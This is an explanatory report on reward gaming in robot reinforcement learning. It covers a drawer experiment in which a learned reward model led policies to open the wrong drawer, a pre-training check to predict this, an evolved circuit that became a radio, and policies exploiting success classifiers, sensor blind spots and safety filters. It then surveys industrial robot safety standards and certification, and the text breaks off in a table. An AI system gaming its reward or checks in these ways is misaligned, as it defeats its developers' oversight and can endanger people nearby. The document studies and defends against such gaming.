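*CriticHack* explains this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that discourages large changes to the policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces an execution τ, and r(τ) its reward. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from π₀. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one execution to another cannot help, so r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must have the same value for every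 execution. Therefore

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Now group the executions by outcome. If outcome c had probability p₀(c) before training, its new probability is

p(c) = p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

where both averages are over the starting policy's executions. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. This gives

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (E[r | c] − E[r]) / β].

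An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all executions, even if its reward is lower than the reward for success.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 over all executions, which implies an average of about .18 for the other failures. Successes and wrong-object failures both average well above .32, so their shares should grow while the share of other failures shrinks. For example, if β is 1 and every execution earns its group's average, successes rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, while other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

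The researchers made a more careful prediction by reweighting the individual executions until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and measured a rise of 10.0 over eight runs. For wrong-object failures, they predicted a rise of 7.2 points and measured 10.2. Some error is expected, because reweighting can only change how often the policy does things it already does, whereas fine-tuning can also create new behaviour.

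The rule also suggests that a better starting policy may be safer to train. If a policy succeeded in 90% of attempts and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of failure, with the same average scores as before, the overall average would be about .616. That is slightly above the .61 for wrong-object failures, so mild training should make them a little rarer. This no longer holds if the reward model scores wrong-object failures above successes, as Robometer did on the second layout (.70 against .63). Strong optimisation can then replace successes with wrong-object failures. In a restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 trials in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

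In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one. The score for wrong stacks should therefore be compared with the score for correct stacks rather than with the average over all executions. With a nearly red decoy in the position that Robometer favoured, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct stacks .55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and training raised their share from 20% to 69%.

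When the researchers swapped the two cubes, wrong stacks averaged .52 and correct stacks .73. This time they predicted that wrong stacks would not become more common, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. A developer who had compared .52 with the overall average of .34 would have predicted an increase. To apply the rule, a developer has to know which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another.

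### A check before training

Because the rule uses only the starting policy, a developer can apply it before training. The developer collects one set of executions from that policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with, training will probably make them more common. In the experiments, the check took 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 in one training run. If there is no simulator to supply the labels, a person can assign them by watching the videos.

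The check was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, predicting growth in five and no growth in four. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. But the studies involve only two tasks and mostly one reward model, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated successes would be. The check also finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label. If the evaluators had recorded only whether the middle drawer opened, there would have been no wrong-object group to compare.

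If the check predicts growth, the reward has to change, because training more gently doesn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures under Robometer rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a shorter run would only have produced fewer of them.

To remove the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object, the researchers edited each simulated attempt before scoring it. They put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, rendered the camera frames again, and had Robometer score the new frames. A video of the robot opening the upper drawer now showed it pulling at nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Training on this reward raised success in simulation by 14.1 points (±4.1) and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 (±3.7), about the same as the control reward. In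 the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most damage, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

On the real arm, the repaired policies had a wrong-object failure rate 13.3 points (±10.0) lower than the Robometer policies and about the same success rate. The researchers tested the repaired policies after the other three groups rather than in the same rounds, so this comparison is slightly weaker than the main one.

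The researchers also tried a simpler repair that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, but it failed. The starting policy had succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, and in 85 of those successes it had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. Training on this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

With the repair that works, the reward no longer reflects what happens to the other objects. A household robot trained this way would lose no reward for knocking over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, so someone would have to add a separate penalty for such damage. The method also needs a simulator that can put objects back and render the scene again, so it can't correct rewards during practice on a real robot.

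### The circuit that became a radio

In an older case, the optimisation ran on physical hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, measured each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from those that scored best. The target was a frequency of 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

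Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the signal, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and k a constant. Below that frequency, only a counted. The 20 readings together took 2 milliseconds.

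Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

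The signal-strength term served the same purpose as the progress terms engineers add to robot rewards, and it opened a similar loophole. A simulation would not have revealed this loophole unless its designers had included the computers across the room.

Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Several stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits in an earlier experiment worked only with an oscilloscope attached. This wasn't specification gaming, because the circuits did what Layzell wanted. But an oscillator that worked only in that room could score as well as one that would work anywhere.

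Bird and Layzell had physical evidence for their explanation. The output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a person's hand came near, which fits the very sensitive input a radio needs. But they don't say how many circuits became radios, and the experiment had no control condition that produced comparable circuits without the amplitude reward. The experiment shows that gaming can occur on hardware, but not how often.

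### Learned judges of success

Robots that practise on hardware often get their reward from a success classifier, a network that judges from camera images whether the task is complete. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) warned that a policy can learn to reach situations that are unlike the classifier's training images and that the classifier wrongly classifies as successes. They trained real robots to push mugs onto a coaster, place books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object, with one to four hours of practice per task.

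To fix this, Singh and colleagues had a person check the images that the classifier scored highest, because a policy can exploit the classifier only through images wrongly rated as successful. Each training run required the person to answer 25 to 75 questions. The researchers also tried asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, a common choice in machine learning, but that didn't work very well.

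*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later system, HIL-SERL, in which a person also takes over the controls when the robot is about to make a mistake. The paper reports a 100% success rate on every task. This is good evidence that gaming didn't persist on those tasks, provided the final count of successes didn't rely on the classifier that supplied the reward.

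Engineers still design against false successes. In *EvoHIL* (2026), the classifier triggers a reward only if its score stays above a high threshold for several frames in a row, so the robot sometimes gets no reward for a real success. The classifier's success labels become positive training examples only if a person confirms them, because otherwise it could learn to repeat a single confident mistake.

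These precautions show that the engineers expect policies to exploit classifiers, but not how often they do. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare the classifier's outputs with an independent record of the outcomes at several points in training. In the drawer experiment, the simulator and a fixed measurement of the real drawers provided such a record.

### How good is the hardware record?

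The drawer experiment is the only one of these cases with a control reward, repeated training runs and an outcome measure independent of the reward, but its scope is narrow. The simulations covered two tasks, and the hardware trials covered one of them, with one arm and three training runs per reward. The upper drawer started partly open and the middle one closed, which may have made the wrong drawer easier to pull and made Robometer more likely to score pulling it as progress. The 24.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often robots in general act on the wrong object.

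Not every learned reward has this effect either. In the restricted experiments with 24 noise sequences, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer and in none of the six with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction.

Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of the 26 in their collection had not appeared in writing before. Details change in the retelling. They describe one radio circuit with a near-perfect score, but Bird and Layzell describe several with high scores and report ten runs that worked. Their abstract mentions an algorithm "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks". This seems to refer to the claw that exploited a camera angle, and that claw existed only in simulation.

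Gaming on hardware is probably more common than published reports suggest. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) found that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no description of the failures. A paper like that about the Robometer policies would have reported an improvement from 10.8% to 17.5% on the real arm without mentioning the upper drawer.

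The people running the trials may also miss the failures. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real robots with little human help and uses a trained classifier to decide whether each trial succeeded. If the classifier misses the same errors as the reward, it will count a gamed trial as a success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that such false successes can enter the next training set as good examples. In its simulations, a detector that used only the robot's own motion readings relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to pick up.

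The number of trials required makes the problem worse. *CriticHack* reports an earlier version of the hardware test that ran one policy per condition for 40 trials each. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but with so few trials the difference could have been chance. The later test needed 480 trials to compare four conditions on one task. Researchers who mainly want to know whether their method works have little reason to run that many.

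In these cases, researchers recorded how far drawers moved, how a circuit's output behaved, or whether a task succeeded, but none measured the risk of injury. A robot that opens the wrong drawer may be no more likely to hurt anyone, and one that completes its task may still hit a bystander. To estimate the risk of injury, researchers would need to record how fast the arm moves near people and how hard it hits them, neither of which affects whether a trial counts as a wrong-object failure.

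## What must a robot prove to be certified as safe?

Regulators approve an industrial robot mainly based on its risk of injury, not how well it does its task. Companies that sell robotic arms in the European Union must meet the health and safety requirements of EU machinery law. Those requirements are general, so most makers follow detailed technical standards. Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), authorities presume that a machine built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission added the 2025 editions of the two main standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2, to the list.

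### From a hazard to a required grade

The work begins with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. An engineer describes what the machine is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the engineer first tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design, for example with a weaker motor or a rounded edge. The engineer next adds guards and safety functions, then warnings about any remaining risk. The engineer then repeats the assessment, because a guard can create a new hazard.

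ISO 12100 applies to every kind of machine, so it is too general to settle the details for robots. In a notice, the UK government (2026) calls it an essential framework but says it is not enough by itself to show conformity with British rules. ISO 10218 supplies the details for robots and takes precedence where it differs from a more general standard.

The engineer may rely on a safety function that stops the arm when someone comes close. ISO 13849 grades such functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Certifico reproduces the chart for choosing the required level, which depends on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. For an arm that could crush the hand of someone who works beside it all day, the chart requires level d if the person can usually pull away and level e if they almost never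 can.

To answer these questions, the engineer has to know how the arm will move. This is straightforward for a conventional program that repeats one path, but with a learned policy the engineer must either assume the worst motion the hardware allows or limit the motion by some other means.

ISO 10218-2 now offers default grades, so the engineer needn't derive each one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists several. An emergency stop, which a person presses, needs level c. A protective stop, which a sensor or guard triggers, needs level d, and so does the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The 2025 edition puts very weak robots in a separate class, and they usually need only level b. To depart from a default, an engineer must do a more thorough risk assessment. Makers can also grade safety functions under another standard, IEC 62061,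 which uses safety integrity levels (SIL). The defaults pair SIL 2 with level d and SIL 1 with level c.

### What performance level d means

At level d, a safety function fails dangerously, on average, at least once every ten million hours but less than once every million hours. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a stop circuit no longer cuts the power.

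exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) shows how such a rate comes about. It covers the ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair that detects people near a robot. The listed rates add up to 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours. The sensor's self-tests catch 2,801 of these, about 95%, so the machine can go to a safe state. The other 150 go unnoticed, which gives

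150 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

That is near the better end of level d. But the stopping function also needs a controller and brakes, and its failure rate is the sum of the rates of all three parts. If the controller and the brakes each failed at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, each would meet the rate for level d, but the total would be 11.5 × 10⁻⁷, which only meets the rate for level c. The exida certificate therefore requires whoever builds the complete function to repeat the calculation.

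Engineers calculate these rates from component data rather than by counting injuries or running the robot for millions of hours. Some of the calculation methods assume that parts fail at a constant rate, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3* notes that users must check whether this is true of their system. The assumption is reasonable for many electronic parts, but it doesn't fit design errors. A sensor mounted too high to detect a crouching person will miss that person every time, even when all its parts work. Standards deal with design errors through rules about how the maker specifies, builds and checks the product, and exida assessed Sonair's design process separately from the failure rates. Gaming resembles a design error because it can happen without a part failing, as when the reversing Roomba hit the furniture while its switches still worked.

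### The arm and its installation

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats a robot arm without a gripper or a task as partly completed machinery, because it can't yet do much work or much harm. Part 2 covers the finished installation, which is the responsibility of the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, workpieces, sensors and any fences. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that is acceptable beside a worker when it handles sponges might be unacceptable when it handles knives.

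Integrators have two main ways to let an arm work near people without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between robot and person, and the robot slows or stops before they can meet. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + margin,

where v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking, and d_s the distance it covers while braking. As an illustration, take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and a braking distance of 0.15 m. The robot must start to react when the person is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m away, plus a margin for measurement error.

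The other way, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it mild enough to avoid injury. Part 2 limits both force, which matters most for broad contact such as a blow from the arm, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps one that can't.

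A simple model shows why clamping is worse. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy of the collision, ½μv², equals the energy in the spring, F²/2k, so the peak force is

F = v√(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm's moving mass is 9 kg, the hand's is 1 kg, the stiffness is 50,000 N/m and the limit is 200 N. Then μ is 0.9 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.94 m/s. If the hand is flat on a table, it can't recoil, so μ rises to the arm's full 9 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.30 m/s. This leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact.

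The pressure a robot puts on a person depends on the area of contact. A force of 200 N produces 20 N/cm² when spread over a 10 cm² pad, but 400 N/cm² at a corner with an area of 0.5 cm². Integrators therefore measure contact on the finished installation, usually by driving the robot into an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a body part. The contents list for Part 2 in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025) has separate clauses on assessing contacts between robot and operator and on verifying the limits.

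### What one certificate covers

EU law lets the makers of most machines declare conformity themselves, but many also pay an outside body for a certificate. *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (Robotics 24/7, 2026) reports that Mantis's MR-1 arm obtained one in February 2026. The company intends the arm to work at high speed near people without a fence. Sensors in the arm detect moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed in response.

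D2P Magazine, relying on a company press release, reports that the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm has 47 safety functions, all at level d. It can carry 5 kg, reach 900 mm and move at up to 10 m/s.

These facts are useful to a buyer, but the press release doesn't mention Part 2, which governs the installation. It calls the robot "safe out of the box", yet the buyer still has to choose a gripper, a task and a place for the arm, and an integrator has to assess the result. The arm's speed makes that assessment harder. At 10 m/s it would travel a metre, more than its own reach, in a tenth of a second, so it has to detect a person and slow down well before they are close. Certification to level d shows that the safety functions should rarely fail, but not that the 47 functions are enough for a particular job.

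Other certificates are narrower. TÜV SÜD (2026) tested the Franka Research 3, the model of arm used in the drawer experiment, together with its controller. The certificate lists only ISO 13849-1, at level d and category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. Robometer's training could make the arm pull the wrong drawer more often without affecting this grade, because the policy isn't one of the safety functions. SGS's *Dobot CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026) concerns only the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1. SGS certified another arm under an American standard, on the condition that it runs behind fences whenever its collaborative functions are off.

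| What is assessed | By whom | Against which standard | What remains to be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair's person-detecting sensor | exida | ISO 13849 and two standards for electronic safety devices | The rest of the stopping function, and where the sensor goes |
| Franka arm and controller | TÜV SÜD | ISO 13849-1 | The other robot requirements, the gripper and the task |
| Mantis MR-1 arm | SGS's Finnish subsidiary | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 | The gripper, the task and the workplace |
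| A finished installation | The integrator, sometimes with an outside body | ISO 10218-2 | Any use beyond the stated one |

The evidence for the finished installation consists of the risk assessment, the calculations for each safety function, measurements of stopping distance and contact, and the instructions. TÜV Rheinland, for example, helps integrators with risk assessments and validates their safety functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that the integrator must also give the user a handbook explaining the installation's intended use and limits. If a learned policy starts handling objects outside that intended use, the measurements may no longer apply.

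### Why learned policies stay outside the safety functions

A speed monitor can be very simple. It reads the arm's speed from two sensors and cuts the power if either reading is above 250 mm/s or if the two disagree. An engineer can write down exactly what it should do, work out what happens when each part fails, and check every branch of the program.

Engineers have no sound way to calculate a performance level for a vision-language-action model that is in charge of stopping the arm. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and no written specification states the right output for every possible camera image. A developer can count its mistakes on a set of test images, but the resulting error rate applies only to similar images. Further training can also change the model's response to any input, so earlier evidence may no longer hold.

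General-purpose robot models also fall short of other industrial requirements. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 of these models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction. The individual scores are rough because a language model made most of the judgements, though the researchers checked it against experts.

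The usual solution is to put a separate, simpler system between the motors and the policy that chooses the motion. Sharif argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) that this system must behave predictably even when the AI's perception fails. Sharif co-founded 3Laws, a robot safety company, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. So does Sonair, which promotes its sensor as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI (New Equipment Digest, *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*).

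Outsiders can't always tell whether a robot's certified safety functions contain learned components. Leonida (2026), in *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety*, attributes the MR-1's awareness of its surroundings to artificial intelligence, while Mantis attributes it to a range-based detection system. Neither account makes clear whether any of the robot's 47 certified functions contains a learned component.

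### Does an independent layer make gaming harmless?

If the safety layer works, an approval body arguably doesn't need to know whether the policy games its reward. The layer blocks any command that would break a limit on speed, force or separation, whichever policy sent it. The guarantee therefore covers untested policies, including those that have learned to exploit a reward model. Testing the policy itself can't provide the same guarantee, because tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try.

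For the hazards that the layer measures, this argument is largely correct, and I expect it to persuade most safety engineers. An arm that opens the wrong drawer can't hit a bystander any harder than the force limit allows. But the limit applies to each contact separately and doesn't restrict the number of contacts. A policy that saves time by brushing past a worker's elbow could do so hundreds of times a day, although the integrator had assumed that contact would be rare.

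Picking up the wrong object can also make the contact measurements unreliable. Suppose an integrator measures the pressure while the gripper holds a sponge, and the policy later picks up a pair of scissors. The force limit still works, but the same force now acts on a much smaller area. The pressure may then exceed the pressure limit unless the safety layer can recognise the object or allows for the sharpest one within reach.

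Some harms don't depend on the robot's speed, force or separation from people. A robot can hand over the wrong medicine slowly and gently. It can leave a hot pan within a child's reach and move well away before the child arrives. It can also open its gripper and drop a load on someone's head. If the safety layer limits the arm to 0.25 m/s, a 5 kg load moving with it has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. The same load dropped from 1.5 m above a person hits them at 5.4 m/s with about 74 joules, more than 400 times as much.

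In fairness, the standards were never meant to cover all of this. The scope of ISO 10218-1, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, consumer products, places open to the public and dangerous loads such as molten metal. Part 2 does cover falling objects, mainly through requirements on grippers. An integrator can keep people out from under a load or add a safety function that prevents the gripper from opening above them. Similarly, a barcode reader could check the medicine, and a heat sensor could restrict where the pan may go.

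These additions work well when the robot has one known job. A robot that takes arbitrary instructions would need a check for every harmful thing it might do with every object it might pick up. Each check is also another specification, which the robot could satisfy without serving the check's purpose. For example, a barcode can match the prescription even though the robot hands over two boxes instead of one.

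The layer also has to detect the person. The exida certificate covers the detection of people, body parts and objects larger than the sensor's stated detection capability, within a protective zone. Missing a fingertip below that size, or a person outside the zone, doesn't count as a failure. According to All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots*, the two-dimensional laser scanners on most mobile robots fail to detect some people and obstacles. Sonair sells the alternative, but the limitation is real, because these scanners scan only a flat slice of the room. For example, one mounted at ankle height will miss somebody leaning over a table.

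Training could lead a policy to exploit these blind spots. If the reward favours speed and the robot slows down whenever its sensors detect a person, routes where the sensors miss people will earn more reward. A robot might learn to carry a large box between its sensor and the worker. An engineer can prevent this trick by having the layer treat any space it can't see as occupied, but the robot will then stop more often.

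### Training a policy behind a safety filter

Developers can also use a safety filter during training. A filter checks each command that the policy proposes and, if the command is unsafe, replaces it with the closest safe one:

u = the command in U(x) that is closest to π(x),

where x is the robot's current state, π(x) is the policy's proposal and U(x) is the set of commands that the filter considers safe. This lets a robot practise on hardware with fewer collisions. But the filter becomes part of the world that the policy learns from, and simple examples show how the policy may come to depend on it.

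Suppose the filter limits speed to L and the reward equals the robot's actual speed. If the policy proposes a speed v, the robot moves at the smaller of v and L. A proposal of 10L earns the same reward as a proposal of L, so training doesn't penalize the higher proposal. If somebody later removes the filter, or a fault disables it, the robot will receive a command to move at ten times the limit.

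The developer can charge the policy a penalty c for each unit of speed that the filter removes:

reward = min(v, L) − c · max(0, v − L).

For any positive c, the best proposal is now exactly L. The policy no longer depends on the filter to correct it, but it still works at the limit because the reward is highest there. To keep it further away, the developer also has to penalise speeds close to the limit and accept slower work.

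Working at the limit is acceptable if the limit includes enough margin. A factory owner who paid for a fast arm will want it to run as fast as the rules permit, but sensors are never exact. If the true speed varies around the measured speed with a standard deviation of 2% of the limit, a robot that cruises at the limit will exceed it half the time, and one that cruises 5% below it will exceed it about 0.6% of the time. A margin chosen while watching a cautious policy could be too small for one optimised for speed.

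A developer can instead train the policy without a filter and add one afterwards. The policy then encounters corrections it never experienced in training and may get stuck, for instance by repeatedly choosing a move that the filter blocks. Getting stuck is safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a robot that needs power to stay upright. It also frustrates operators, who may then loosen the filter.

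A policy that relies on safety limits to stop it may also affect the certified layer that enforces them. In category 2 designs, which include Sonair's sensor, the safety function relies on periodic self-tests. Under ISO 13849, these tests should generally run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, unless the system tests itself when the function is needed and can still react in time. A conventional program might trigger a protective stop a few times a day, whereas a policy that has learned to keep going until something stops it might trigger one every few seconds. To look for this, an integrator can log how often the certified layer intervenes and repeat the failure calculations if the number jumps after the policy is retrained.

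## Do newer rules cover learned behaviour and robots that can fall?

An independent safety layer suits an arm bolted to the floor, because the arm is usually safe once its motors stop and the learned policy plays no part in stopping it. But a walking robot may fall when its motors stop, and some robots use a neural network to detect the people they must stop for. Standards bodies and lawmakers are writing rules for both cases, but as of October 2026 most are unfinished or not yet in force. A 2024 technical report describes reward hacking by name, but it is only advisory.

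### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

Many legged robots and some wheeled ones need power and active control to stay upright. Engineers call them dynamically stable. If an emergency stop cuts power to one while it is standing, it falls.

A simple model gives a sense of the danger. Treat the robot as a uniform rigid pole of length L and mass m that tips over about its foot. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, and this energy turns into rotation at a rate ω:

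mgL/2 = ½ · (mL²/3) · ω², so the top lands at v = ωL = √(3gL).

If a robot 1.7 m tall loses power and falls like a rigid pole, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, whatever its mass. The usual limit for an arm in reduced-speed mode is 0.25 m/s. From rest at a lean of 3°, the fall takes about 1.4 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 2 m in that time, so a person who was out of reach when the power went off could be underneath when the robot lands. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would bring it down in a smaller area.

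Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* notes that a falling robot may also drop whatever it is carrying, and that the impact may damage its lithium battery and start a fire.

A safer stop lets the robot crouch or sit down before the power goes off. The motors, sensors and balance controller must keep working for a second or more after a fault, even though the fault may be in the balance controller itself. Developers often train that controller by reinforcement learning, as with the four-legged robot in *DrEureka*. A learned policy that lowers the robot safely to the ground performs a safety function, so it can't stay outside the certified layer as a robot arm's policy does.

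A flaw in the reward can then make the stop unsafe. Suppose the developers count a fall whenever the torso drops below a certain height. The robot could avoid a counted fall by grabbing whatever is within reach, including the shoulder of a person nearby in a warehouse.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is drafting a standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1. The original proposal, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, published by the British standards body BSI, explains why existing standards don't cover them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry. ISO has begun a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, but its working draft leaves balancing robots to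 ISO 25785-1.

In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. Robot Today expected it in 2026 or 2027. European standards bodies began adopting the text in January 2026. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, links the draft to EU machinery law but doesn't mark it as harmonised, so following it wouldn't yet give a maker the legal presumption of conformity that ISO 10218 gives.

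The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A remotely steered humanoid could therefore be out of scope even though it balances by itself and falls just as hard. A later Part 2 will cover installations, as ISO 10218-2 does for robot arms. In the meantime, North American makers can use TR R15.108, a voluntary technical report. According to Robot Today, it offers a method for analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots.

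The draft itself isn't public, so any judgement about gaming has to rest on its published scope and Novanta's account. Novanta writes that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. An assessor would then examine how the robot behaves when it loses its balance, not the reward that trained it. The advantage is that a requirement on the outcome applies equally to hand-written and learned controllers. But someone still has to define the outcome in measurable terms, and a requirement such as "The robot shall come to rest without falling" would allow the robot to lean on a person.

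The working group can draw on a framework that a study group at IEEE, an engineering association, published in September 2025. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International led the work of more than 60 contributors. The framework covers how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). It isn't a standard, so a robot can't pass or fail it. Prather expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months.

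Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes two kinds of stability standard. One would measure how well a robot keeps its balance, and the other would govern how it behaves when it becomes unstable or a person does something unexpected. This division helps detect gaming. If a test measured only the hardest push a robot could withstand, training for it would favour a long, fast step to the side. A behaviour standard could forbid that step when somebody is standing in the way.

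### Robots in homes

The closest standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which is about 12 years old. A revision was moving into final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The revision addresses how to identify hazards, assess risks and describe intended uses. Lee criticises it for having no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise when people and robots respond to each other.

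In a factory, an integrator can restrict the task, the workspace and who enters it. Lee argues that nobody can do this for a home robot without defeating its purpose, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. People also adjust their behaviour to the robot, which changes what it perceives and does next, so Lee thinks safety depends on the robot and the person together. A standard also has to make assumptions about the person, such as how they walk. For example, ISO 13849 requires an engineer to judge whether a person could avoid the harm, and the answer may differ between a factory worker and someone with a walking frame. Lee wants older adults, who are often the intended users, to have a say in these assumptions.

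Lee says guidance related to the standard recognises hazards from unpredictable behaviour and incorrect autonomous decisions. An assessor could treat reward gaming as a cause of either. But without a test method, one assessor might ask the maker how often the robot acts on the wrong object, while another accepts a sentence saying the risk is low. A fixed test would make their verdicts more consistent, but the maker could tune the robot to it. ISO sells the text of ISO 13482, so this assessment of the revision relies on Lee's account.

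### China's standard system

Robot Today reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released HEIS, a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it. It has six parts: common terms, computing and AI models, limbs and components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications.

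It addresses learned behaviour more directly than ISO 10218 does. It includes specifications for vision-language-action models and covers their data from collection through training to use. It also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and the grade stays with the robot wherever it works, whereas ISO 10218 requires an integrator to assess each installation.

Regulating the training data wouldn't necessarily expose a faulty reward. The arm in the drawer experiment started from ordinary demonstrations, and the problem came from the reward model that scored its practice. Robot Today also reports that the application part of the Chinese standards focuses on how well robots succeed at tasks in each setting. The arm trained against Robometer would have counted as improved if success were the only measure. It isn't clear from Robot Today's summary whether the standards also require makers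 to record the type of failure.

### Machine learning inside safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, describes reward hacking. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives its publication date as January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition and contains the full text. The report gives an example of how to classify a use of AI by its role in safety. The robot examples in this table are illustrations.

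| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
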